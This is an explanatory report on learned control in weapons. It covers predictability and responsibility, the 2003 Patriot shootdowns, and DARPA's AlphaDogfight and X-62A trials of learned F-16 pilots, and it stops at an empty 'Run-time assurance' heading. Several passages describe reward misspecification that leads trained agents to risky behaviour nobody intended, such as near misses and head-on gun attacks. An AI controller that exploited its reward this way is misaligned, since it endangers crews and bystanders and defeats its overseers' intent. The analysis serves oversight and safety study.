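# Operator understanding, predictability and responsibility in military systems with learned control

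## Learned control, predictability and understanding

Learned control is control of a vehicle or weapon by a model trained on data or simulated trials, rather than by rules that a programmer wrote. Armed forces now test or use such models in fighter aircraft, uncrewed boats and attack drones, where the software may steer, pick out targets, or do both. Air defence batteries could fire on incoming missiles by themselves decades ago, but they followed written instructions that an officer or a lawyer could, with patience, follow line by line. Nobody can do that with a trained model, so much of the argument about these weapons concerns what their users can know in advance. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) recounts how states have carried on this argument formally since 2017 in a group of government experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional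 Weapons.

### A rule and a policy

Suppose a small uncrewed boat has to reach a marker buoy without hitting anything. A programmer can give it a rule to turn 30 degrees to starboard if the sensor reports an object within 50 metres. This may be a poor rule, because the boat will swerve for a floating crate as readily as for a swimmer, and if a second vessel lies to starboard, the boat will turn into it. But anyone who reads the rule can predict this behaviour before the boat leaves the quay.

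The other way is to train the boat. Engineers build a simulated stretch of water and have a neural network steer the boat through it. The network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The engineers also define a reward, such as one point for every metre gained towards the buoy, minus 1,000 for a collision and minus a tenth of a point for each hard turn of the rudder. At first the boat steers badly. After each batch of simulated trips, an algorithm shifts the weights a little so that actions which led to high scores become more likely. The aim is to find the set of weights, θ, that maximises the total reward for a trip, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, averaged over many trips. The result is a policy, a function a = π_θ(s) that takes in what the boat senses (s), such as its speed and heading and the range and bearing of nearby objects, and outputs the rudder and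 throttle settings (a).

The trained boat has no fixed rule to turn at 50 metres. It may turn at 80 metres when it is going fast and at 20 when it is going slowly, or it may slow down and pass behind the obstacle, which no one programmed it to do. This flexibility is the reason for training it, but it also leads to unexpected behaviour. The reward above does not penalise near misses, so a boat that passes one metre from a kayak scores better than a boat that goes round, and the engineers may find this out only when they watch it happen.

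Reading the weights would not have warned them. A modest network for this boat might have ten inputs, two layers of 64 internal units and two outputs, which makes 4,994 adjustable numbers. Each internal unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The range to the kayak feeds all 64 units in the first layer, those feed all 64 in the second, and the rudder angle is a weighted sum of the second layer's outputs. A weight of 0.37 between the two layers has no meaning of its own, because its effect on the rudder depends on which other units are active, and that depends on where the boat is.

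The controller can be fully deterministic, and a laptop can compute the exact rudder angle for any one set of inputs. But even if each of the ten inputs can take only 20 values, there are about ten trillion combinations, and every movement of the rudder changes the inputs that follow. To find out whether the boat ever turns towards a swimmer, someone has to run the controller and observe the result, and they can test only a sample of the possible situations.

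This makes the boat a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs a person can see but whose inner workings do not show that person why it produced a given output. Black boxes are harder to test. DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the US Defense Department's manual for developmental test and evaluation, lists among its challenges that black-box components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". A tester can use the cases tried to infer how the written rule will perform in other cases, but that inference is much weaker for the network. More legible "glass-box" models exist, such as linear models, but Puscas reports that they are far less powerful. Engineers can also attach explanations to an opaque model, though experiments are needed to establish whether these help the people who receive them.

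### Where the learning sits

A single craft can combine learned and written parts. Learning can be used in perception, where a network turns camera pixels into "small boat, 93 per cent"; in movement, as with the trained helm; or in target selection, where a model's output determines which detected objects the weapon will attack. Where it is used matters, because a written rule makes the craft only as predictable as the rule's inputs. If the boat keeps its 50-metre rule and a trained network now reports what counts as an object, the rule still fits on one line, but no one can tell from reading it whether the boat will turn for a swimmer with only his head above the water.

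What happens downstream of the learned part matters at least as much. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows one opaque recognition model through two settings. In the first it flags a person as armed, a human looks at the video footage, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. In the second the same model sits inside a weapon that selects and engages whatever the model labels a threat, perhaps beyond the range of the operator's data link, and then there may be nobody who can halt a mistaken attack once it has begun. The model and its error are identical in both. (The paper also objects to saying that machines "decide" or "choose"; "select" is best read as shorthand for an output that sets off an action.)

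Learning and autonomy are separate. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of research at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, define autonomy as a system's latitude in how it reaches its goals and intelligence as its ability to find the best course towards them. They add that a system has autonomy because people grant it, not because the system has become more intelligent. A trained model can therefore have no latitude, even when a battery that runs on plain rules has a great deal.

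### Frozen models and models that go on learning

Most trained systems stop learning before deployment. Engineers freeze the weights and copy them into every boat of the type, so all the boats have the same policy. Ayeza Areej's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, in Homeland Security Newswire, contrasts these static systems with continual learning, in which a model keeps updating on new data after deployment. Testers can measure a static system in known scenarios and find its weaknesses, and a commander can rely on the results to some degree. A certificate for an adaptive system describes only the version that was tested, and the system may have changed since. An adversary can also tamper with the data an adaptive system learns from, through camouflage, deception or electronic warfare.

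If a system keeps learning in service, training on one unit may not prepare a crew for another of the same type. For example, two boats could leave the factory identical. One spends three months in a harbour full of fishing floats, where swerving for every small object slows it down, and its weights shift until it ignores small objects. The other patrols open water and still turns to avoid them. A sailor who trained on the second boat and then takes the first past a bathing beach will wrongly expect it to avoid swimmers, even though the boats share a type and manual and the sailor is certified to operate them.

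Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, named the two kinds of knowledge the sailor needs. "Type training" covers how a model of weapon works and learns, and "unit familiarity" is knowledge of what one particular machine has learned so far. Type training is enough for howitzers, because a soldier who can operate one M777 can operate any other. Scherer invents a weapon for which it is not enough. The weapon once fought in the Caucasus, where houses with certain features often held snipers. Sent later to Sana'a with orders to strike sniper nests, it fires on a house with similar features and kills ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the street would have known that glare from a nearby glass building made the house a bad place for a sniper. The general, the major and the lieutenant in the chain of command had all used this model before, with similar orders and no trouble.

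Scherer doubts that the army could simply tell its officers what each unit has learned, because a machine collects a mass of data in every fight and it may not be clear which part will matter in the next one. Drawing on interviews and the human-factors literature, Puscas similarly argues that even developers often cannot see how such systems change internally, and that the systems will learn differently in training and in operations, so instructors have no stable behaviour to teach.

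However, this argument applies only to machines that carry lessons from one mission to the next in their own weights. Copies with frozen weights are interchangeable, at least until the manufacturer releases a new version and only part of the fleet has it. Continual learning in weapons also still seems to be mostly a future possibility. Areej, writing in 2026, discusses two recent attacks in Ukraine by drones that reportedly found their targets without a human operator, and says that neither involved a system adapting to battlefield data.

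### Predictability and understanding

People who call a weapon "unpredictable" may mean that it often fails, or that they cannot tell what it will do next. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), written for UNIDIR, separates these meanings. Technical predictability is how consistently a system performs a task as well as it did in testing, and it can be reported as a rate. Operational predictability is how well a person can anticipate the system's individual actions in a given use, so it always depends on the person and the setting.

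Other writers draw these distinctions differently, which causes some confusion. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance), and divides predictability into knowing the process by which the machine works and knowing the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) combines Holland Michel's two senses, but usefully adds that failure can also be predictable.

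Understandability is the degree to which a given person can grasp how and why a system behaves as it does, so it varies from person to person. The engineer who wrote the reward for the trained boat has some idea why it passes kayaks so closely, but a sailor with two days' instruction has none. Even the engineer may have no idea at four in the morning in a crowded strait. Spazian and colleagues, drawing on the 2020 study, say that neither predictability nor understandability is a fixed or universally measurable quality, since both depend on the user's capacity and on the surroundings. A manufacturer's claim that its system is "understandable" is therefore incomplete unless the manufacturer specifies the user.

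The boat can have any one of the three qualities without the other two.

Suppose the trained boat avoided collisions on 999 of 1,000 test runs and does just as well in service. Its technical predictability is high, but the sailor on watch may still have no idea whether it will go left or right round the next trawler, or why. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the problem extends to correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. An unexpected manoeuvre, even a correct one, can endanger a crew working alongside if they have steered into the same gap.

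Now suppose that the trained boat always stops in fog, although it never did so in testing. After the third foggy morning, the crew can tell exactly what it will do, which gives them operational predictability, but the boat is still performing far below its test results and no one knows why.

Understanding on its own is perhaps the least expected of the three. The programmer who wrote the 50-metre rule understands that boat completely. But in a harbour full of drifting floats, each turn brings new objects within 50 metres and triggers another turn. She can easily explain each turn after it happens, but she cannot forecast the boat's track for the next two minutes, and its performance is nothing like what it was in open water.

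Learning to predict a machine only by watching it is especially risky in practice, because the familiarity feels like understanding. The crew knows how the machine usually behaves but not which conditions that behavior depends on, so it gets no warning when those conditions no longer hold.

### Distribution shift

People often use a system in conditions that differ from those in which engineers trained and tested it. This difference is called distribution shift. In the simulator, every obstacle gave a clean radar return, but at sea there is rain, spray, and a wooden dinghy that hardly shows on radar. If the network receives ten numbers unlike any in its training data, it will still produce a rudder angle, with no sign that the inputs were unfamiliar, unless its designers have added a check for this.

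This problem is worse in war than it would be for a ferry. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) argues that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in tests, and that they will inevitably fail in ways that cannot be anticipated. UNIDIR's announcement of the study said that field data must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used in development, and that harsh, changing and hostile environments make this difficult. In the same announcement, Holland Michel said that autonomous systems are unique in having failure modes that are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

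"Unforeseeable" is slightly too strong. Engineers cannot list every unusual situation a boat will meet, but they can make it stop when its sensors disagree, and a user can keep it out of waters unlike those of the trials. They can take these precautions without predicting the particular failure, but both depend on someone knowing what the trials covered and passing that information on.

### Who needs to know what

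That knowledge is spread across several people, who need different parts of it. Developers should know which behaviour the reward function rewards, what the training data left out and where the simulator differs from real conditions at sea. Only they are in a position to know this, but they are not always keen to share it. An expert whom Puscas interviewed said that engineers tend to show where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Testers have to turn the developers' account into an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system has passed its tests and is approved for use. If the model changes afterwards, somebody must determine whether the envelope still holds, which is a matter for rules on retesting.

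Legal reviewers check whether a state's forces could use a new weapon in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict. For an autonomous weapon, Spazian and colleagues write, reviewers would have to anticipate how it would perform in the proposed tasks and places, model how it could fail and with what effects, establish whether the training and test environments closely match the intended ones, and judge whether the people using it could foresee problems or respond to them. According to the summary, existing test methods need a significant overhaul before such reviews are possible, and the review of a system that keeps learning may need to be revised regularly.

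A commander, the person who authorises the use, does not need to understand most of the engineering. The commander needs to know whether conditions in the strait tonight resemble those in the test waters, what the system does when it fails, and how tightly to limit its area and time of operation. The operator, who launches the boat, supervises it or works beside it, most needs operational predictability, within seconds and for that particular boat. Predictability alone is not enough, because an operator who sees a collision coming cannot prevent it without a working stop command. Puscas lists operational predictability alongside observability, which is being able to see the system's status, and directability, which is being able to influence it.

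Any real case therefore raises the questions of what the users knew about how the system would behave, how far anyone could have predicted that behaviour, and who answered for the outcome.

The third is the hardest to settle by examining the machine. Scherer points out that command responsibility, the doctrine under which a superior answers for a subordinate's crimes, requires that the officer knew or should have known that the specific violation would occur, not just that things go wrong in general. If no officer had such information, and the developers could not have had it either, there may be a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which, on this argument, no person can fairly be held responsible. Spazian and colleagues call this a paradox, because it may not be possible to hold people responsible for technical faults they could not specifically anticipate, yet everyone knows that all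 autonomous systems fail, which is a reason to anticipate harm.

The paradox is weaker than it looks. A commander who cannot predict which fault will occur can still predict that a fault will do more harm among fishing boats than on an empty range, and can choose where and when to operate accordingly. That is a sound basis for blaming someone who sent the boat in among the fishing fleet without asking what the trials had covered, though on Scherer's reading of the law it probably would not support a criminal conviction.

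## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system that the US Army first fielded in 1984. It classifies the objects on its radar by written criteria, so it can show which difficulties with learned control also arise without learning. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft within a fortnight, killing all three airmen aboard. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado, flown by Kevin Main with David Rhys Williams as navigator, which was hit over Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003 (22 March in the time zone that British documents use). The second was a US Navy F/A-18, flown by Nathan White, which was hit near Karbala in central Iraq on 2 April.

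The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The American counterpart is a short public summary of a classified review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice.

### The Tornado engagement

The trouble began with the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which replies with a code when a ground station sends it a signal. The relevant modes were the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1, which all Coalition aircraft used. The groundcrew checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, but the RAF board could find no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any IFF signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure, possibly one that gave no warning in the cockpit. The navigator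 checked his switches at the right times and had no reason to suspect a fault.

The Tornado crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to Ali Al Salem air base. These had been set without considering where the Patriot batteries were. As the aircraft began its descent, a battery searching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it.

Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. The crew's display showed a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Such a symbol shows how the computer has classified a track, but not how narrowly the track met the criteria.

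The Patriot crew interrogated the track and got no reply. Their Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The RAF board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it would presumably not have replied in Mode 1 either.

They also had very little to check the symbol against. The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The RAF board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own rather than that the machine was working without people. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed if they had had a better view of the surrounding airspace.

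The crew had about one minute to decide. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had held their fire. But Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and anyone who believed the computer's classification would have thought that waiting let a missile come closer. The crew fired, within their rules of engagement, and hit the aircraft at just under 18,000 feet.

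### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders tried to add a second check before Patriot could fire. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) what they did and why it failed. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

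On 2 April a battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected what it took to be a missile aimed at itself and the troops it was defending. US Central Command found that these reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the threat was real, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The agreement was weaker evidence than it must have seemed, because the two batteries used the same type of equipment and the centre relied on their reports.

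The tactical director at the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so making a launcher ready amounted to ordering it to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

The two accounts differ on what was on the radar. Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, but did not publicly explain how. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference had created a false track. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker for the last part of its flight, found no missile where the track indicated one and locked on to the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, stricter criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have saved White, because the radar data itself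 was wrong.

### Training, trust and earlier warnings

Patriot did its job of defending against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board, batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. In the same 30 days, Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there were millions of occasions when a unit might observe a friendly aircraft.

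If there were two million such occasions, two fatal errors would be a rate of one in a million, which would look excellent in a test report. But Hawley counts eleven engagements of supposed ballistic missiles in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. (The Tornado was in fact labelled an anti-radiation missile, but the proportion matters more here than the label.) A crew about to fire needed to know this second rate, nearly one in five. Nobody could have told them that in advance, though they could have been told that almost everything in the sky was friendly.

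The Defense Science Board found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators were trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly matched to this war. The RAF board noted that the crew had practised recognising generic threats rather than the particular threats from Iraq, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The Army had taught something close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

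The Army had also had warnings. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to Hawley, Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile system built for nuclear war, where a mistaken launch was a tolerable risk. Early studies found the mode too brittle for the crowded lower airspace, and the first guidance to units was not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, short-range ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control. The Army was pleased with automatic mode after the war, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, and it then reduced both its crews' experience and their training.

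In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers. A specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003. Hawley has an obvious interest in this account, but the Defense Science Board's complaint about IFF supports the general view that a known weakness was left unfixed. Hawley also limits his claim to foresight, writing that human-factors researchers can predict the kinds of error that will occur but are very weak at predicting how many there will be or when.

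### Who answered for the deaths

Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that no one had been charged or disciplined. The American investigators attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, but the RAF board identified eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and misleading instructions for flying without IFF.

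At the 2006 inquest, the British coroner Andrew Walker called the deaths "entirely avoidable", criticised the siting of the battery so close to a busy flightpath, and found that its crew had been inadequately trained (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). The RAF board had described the crew as "fully trained". Both descriptions can be true if the crew had completed a course that was wrong for the job, which would shift the question of responsibility from the crew to the people who designed the course.

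After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer's reprimand for failing to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unwarranted and a plain case of hindsight bias. The recommendation seems not to have been followed, since a Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's widow sued Raytheon, the manufacturer. Stearns (2008), in *Memorandum and Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, lists negligent design and manufacture among her claims. The most immediate consequence was that the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence.

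Several people had foreseen this kind of harm, so this was not a responsibility gap in the strict sense. But no one person both knew the system's weaknesses and made the decision to fire. The engineers and psychologists who knew about them did not command the batteries, and the soldiers who fired had been taught that the weaknesses hardly existed.

Commanders are sometimes held responsible for such errors. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators blamed miscommunication, oversights and the captain's poor awareness of the situation. The Navy relieved him the following month but has declined to say what else it did to hold people to account, according to the same article in Air Force Times (2025).

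### Tracing a written rule and tracing a trained model

In the Tornado case, the RAF board could identify the criteria that had failed, which would be much harder with learned control. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board considered that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The published summary omits the actual numbers, but an invented rule can show how such a repair works. Suppose the computer labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it descends more steeply than 10 degrees, points within 5 degrees of the radar and does not answer IFF. The Tornado descends at 12 degrees. Investigators run its recorded track through the rule, see which conditions it met, and check how steeply Iraq's own missiles dive. If those missiles always dive at 30 degrees or more, the investigators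 can raise the threshold from 10 to 25 degrees without changing the rest of the program. They then rerun the tracks of other friendly flights to see how many the rule still mislabels, and simulate real missiles to make sure it still identifies all of them.

If a trained classifier had replaced Patriot's classification rules, it might have given the Tornado's track a score of 0.94 for "anti-radiation missile". Investigators could replay the track and get the same score. By varying the inputs, they might find that a slightly shallower descent would have lowered the score to 0.6. That is useful, but it applies only to this track, and the descent angle may hardly matter at another speed or heading. They could not fix the error by changing a number in a rule. They could add hundreds of descending Tornados to the training data and retrain, but this would shift weights throughout the network, and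 a real missile that resembles a Tornado might now get a low score. They would then have to rerun all the old tests.

The engineers could work around this by raising the score required before the battery fires. That threshold is a single number that people can read, but raising it would also slow the battery's response to real missiles. They could also add a written rule that blocks firing at anything inside an agreed return corridor. Both changes would add rules that people can understand, but the model itself would remain as opaque as before.

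A written criterion also makes it easier to assign blame. Somebody chose those broad limits, and an inquiry can ask who did and what they knew about Iraq's missiles, although the RAF board's public summary names no one. The nearest equivalent for a trained model is the choice of training data, which is linked far less directly to any one bad classification.

The advantage of written rules is easy to exaggerate. The criteria were one of eight factors in the Tornado's loss, and correcting them would not have supplied the missing communications suite. The Defense Science Board also warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the incidents. Being able to read a rule is of limited help to investigators when they cannot establish what inputs it received.

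The system's explicit rules were of little help to the crews. Before the war, someone with access to the criteria could have noticed that a jet descending towards Ali Al Salem with a dead IFF set would meet them. The soldiers in the battery saw only a symbol and had a minute to decide, and their training had not prepared them to doubt the symbol. The F/A-18 shootdown is the clearer case because the rule that mattered was simply that a ready launcher fires in automatic mode. The system used no neural network, yet the officer giving the order did not anticipate what it would do.

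The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less hopeful, because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked for his laboratory's help had described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army changed its training after 2003 and now teaches crews that the system can be wrong and how to query a classification. But Hawley, writing in 2017, found that courses were not substantially longer and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the same sorts of mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script.

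## A learned pilot in a fighter aircraft, from AlphaDogfight to the X-62A

In August 2020 a trained program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. By September 2023 programs of the same kind were steering a real F-16 against another flown by a human. Both events came out of an effort by the Pentagon's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), to increase trust in machines that fight in the air. Nobody died in this case, unlike in the Patriot shootdowns, and it is more useful for showing how much anyone can know about a learned controller before it flies.

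### Training a dogfighter

In a dogfight, aircraft fight at close range, within sight of each other. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes the basic aim as getting behind the opponent. A fighter's gun points forwards, so an attacker behind the opponent can shoot while the opponent cannot shoot back.

Engineers train programs for air combat by reinforcement learning, the same method of trial, error and reward that trained the imaginary boat's helm. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives a full account of Lockheed Martin's program, or agent. The agent's state consists of exact values for the position, speed, attitude and damage of both aircraft, plus its own fuel. Its action is a setting for the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle, which it outputs 50 times per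 simulated second.

The simulator awards points for damage, which the opponent takes while it is between 500 and 3,000 feet away and within about one degree of the agent's nose. The damage per second falls linearly from 1 at 500 feet to 0 at 3,000 feet. An untrained agent moving its controls at random will hardly ever get another aircraft into such a narrow cone, and without a score it has nothing to learn from. The team therefore used reward shaping, adding smaller, more frequent rewards for pointing closer to the opponent or closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low or letting the opponent take aim.

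The agent learns with two kinds of network, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Copies of the simulator run fights with the current actor and store each step. The training program draws 256 stored steps at a time and adjusts the critic so that its estimate for each step moves closer to the reward received plus 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state. It then adjusts the actor's weights to favour actions with high estimates from the critic. Training aims to maximise the expected sum of r_t + αH, where r_t is the reward at each step, H measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α sets the weight of H. The αH term keeps the agent trying alternatives.

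At 50 steps a second, the discount factor of 0.99 compounds quickly. A reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of its value (0.99^50), and a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1 per cent. Training with this factor therefore does little to favour giving up a shot now for a better position later, unless a shaped reward credits the position immediately.

The agent also needs opponents. In self-play it fights earlier copies of itself, whose weights are frozen. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which organised the trials for DARPA, trained its own agents this way. Once the newest version won often enough, the software added a copy of it to the pool of opponents, and training continued with stronger opponents chosen more often. Lockheed Martin started with easy scripted opponents and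 ended up using thirty, in addition to self-play. Some of its policies took a month to train.

Pope and colleagues also found that moving a finished agent to a different type of graphics processor could change the result of a fight. Identical networks given identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million, and at 50 commands a second these differences grew until some wins became losses. Even engineers who had the weights could not count on a fight ending the same way on another machine until the team cut off the extra decimal places in training.

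### How a reward can favour a head-on attack

Suppose another team scores whole fights instead. The agent gets 100 points for shooting the opponent down, loses 100 if the opponent shoots it down, and loses 1 point for every second the fight lasts, so that it does not circle for ever. Its average score is

R = 100 × P(win) − 100 × P(loss) − c × T,

where T is the average length of a fight in seconds and c, the charge for time, is 1.

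One version of the agent manoeuvres slowly to get behind the opponent. It wins 80 per cent of its fights, loses 5 per cent and draws the rest, and each fight takes 90 seconds, so it scores 80 − 5 − 90 = −15. Another version flies straight at the opponent, shooting. It wins only 60 per cent and loses 30 per cent, but each fight takes 10 seconds, so it scores 60 − 30 − 10 = 20. Training will push the weights towards the head-on attack even though it loses the aircraft six times as often, a risk no instructor would teach a human pilot to take.

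If the team had set c at 0.1, the scores would have been 66 and 29, and training would have favoured the patient version. The ranking changes when c is about 0.56 points per second. An engineer who sets c to 1 because it is a round number may not realise that this also affects how the aircraft fights. The reward also leaves out collisions, much as the boat's reward left out near misses.

Lockheed Martin's agent shows the same effect with a real reward. It combined three policies, and a fourth network selected among them ten times a second. The team rewarded one policy for getting behind the opponent, the position instructors teach. For the other two, the "shooters", it replaced that reward with one for pointing at the opponent from any direction, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Neither the shooters' reward nor the selector's contains a penalty for coming too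 close. DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". However, the team watched playbacks with a former pilot and revised the rewards until it liked the results.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials as a first test before its larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE). It chose eight teams, from small companies to Lockheed Martin, and gave them all the same simulated F-16. The teams competed against agents that APL had built at events in November 2019 and January 2020. The finals ran from 18 to 20 August 2020, online because of the pandemic. The teams faced APL's agents on the first day and each other on the second, and the best four played a knockout on the third. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4.

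Heron's agent then fought a human pilot with the call sign "Banger", who flew wearing a virtual-reality headset. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* describes him as a member of the District of Columbia Air National Guard and a recent graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. The five fights began from neutral positions at different altitudes. The agent won all five (DARPA, 2020). Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the same course 5 to 0.

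DeMay and colleagues attribute Heron's success to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. Most of the fights against Banger ended quickly at the merge, the point where the two aircraft pass each other. GTRI, the Georgia Tech research institute that entered one of the other teams, says fighter pilots do not typically take such shots and treats them as a sign of what the agent had learned on its own. A simpler explanation is that the scoring favored these shots. If two simulated aircraft approach at a combined 1,250 feet per second, each is within the other's gun range for two seconds. An agent that keeps its nose within a degree of the target all that time does a full unit of damage, and the scoring rules that Pope and colleagues describe do not penalize it for risking a collision.

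Such aiming was far easier because Heron's agent knew exactly where both aircraft were and how they were moving. DeMay and colleagues list this perfect information among the unrealistic features of the trials. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who co-hosted the broadcast, called the agent's aim "superhuman", according to Aviation Today (2020), but warned that the simulation was very different from real F-16 training. The organisers tried to be fair to Banger by showing him the same information on his display, but a person has to read a range gauge, while the agent received the number directly. GTRI also pointed out that fighter pilots do not usually train in virtual reality.

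The 5 to 0 score is therefore good evidence of the agent's aim in a simulator but weak evidence of its ability in air combat. It also does not show that the agent was hard to predict. Banger lost the last fight too, but he survived the first few passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the agent's plane of attack, which suggests that he had learned roughly what to expect from his four earlier defeats. A wingman would need a different kind of foresight, because he has to know which way the aircraft beside him will turn.

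### The X-62A flights

The next step was a real aircraft, the X-62A, also called VISTA. It is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and software can take over its controls. Learned agents first flew it over several days in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024), citing a Defense Department update, reports 21 test flights between then and September 2023, and the Air Force gives the same number. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, adds that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights.

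Engineers made some of these changes overnight, retraining the agents daily and reprogramming the aircraft to fly the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the 21 flights did not all test the same pilot. Even if the system had stayed the same, 21 flights would be far too few to support a strong claim about reliability.

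In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler does not say who won. Safety pilots in the X-62A could disengage the agent with a separate switch. Kohler writes that they never had to use it "during the dogfights", which leaves open whether they used it on earlier flights.

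The safety pilots had little time to act. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, which seems likely, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would have met in 1.1 seconds. A pilot who waited to see whether the agent would turn away could not have relied on the switch, so he had to know beforehand what the agent would do or trust some other safeguard.

DARPA's *ACE* claims the first in-air tests of AI algorithms flying an F-16 against a human-piloted F-16 at close range. The flights showed that a test team could fly learned agents close to another fighter, with safety pilots aboard and training rules built into the software, without anyone having to intervene in the dogfights. They did not show how the same agents would behave without that team, so Kohler's broader claim that the flights proved "non-deterministic" artificial intelligence can be used safely in aviation is harder to accept.

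Several organisations worked on the agents. Kohler names EpiSci, Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works and Shield AI among the industrial partners. Johns Hopkins APL built the software framework that connected their agents to the aircraft and coordinated changes to the agents, the control laws and the onboard software. Flights continued in 2024, and on 2 May Frank Kendall, the Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it.

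### Run-time assurance

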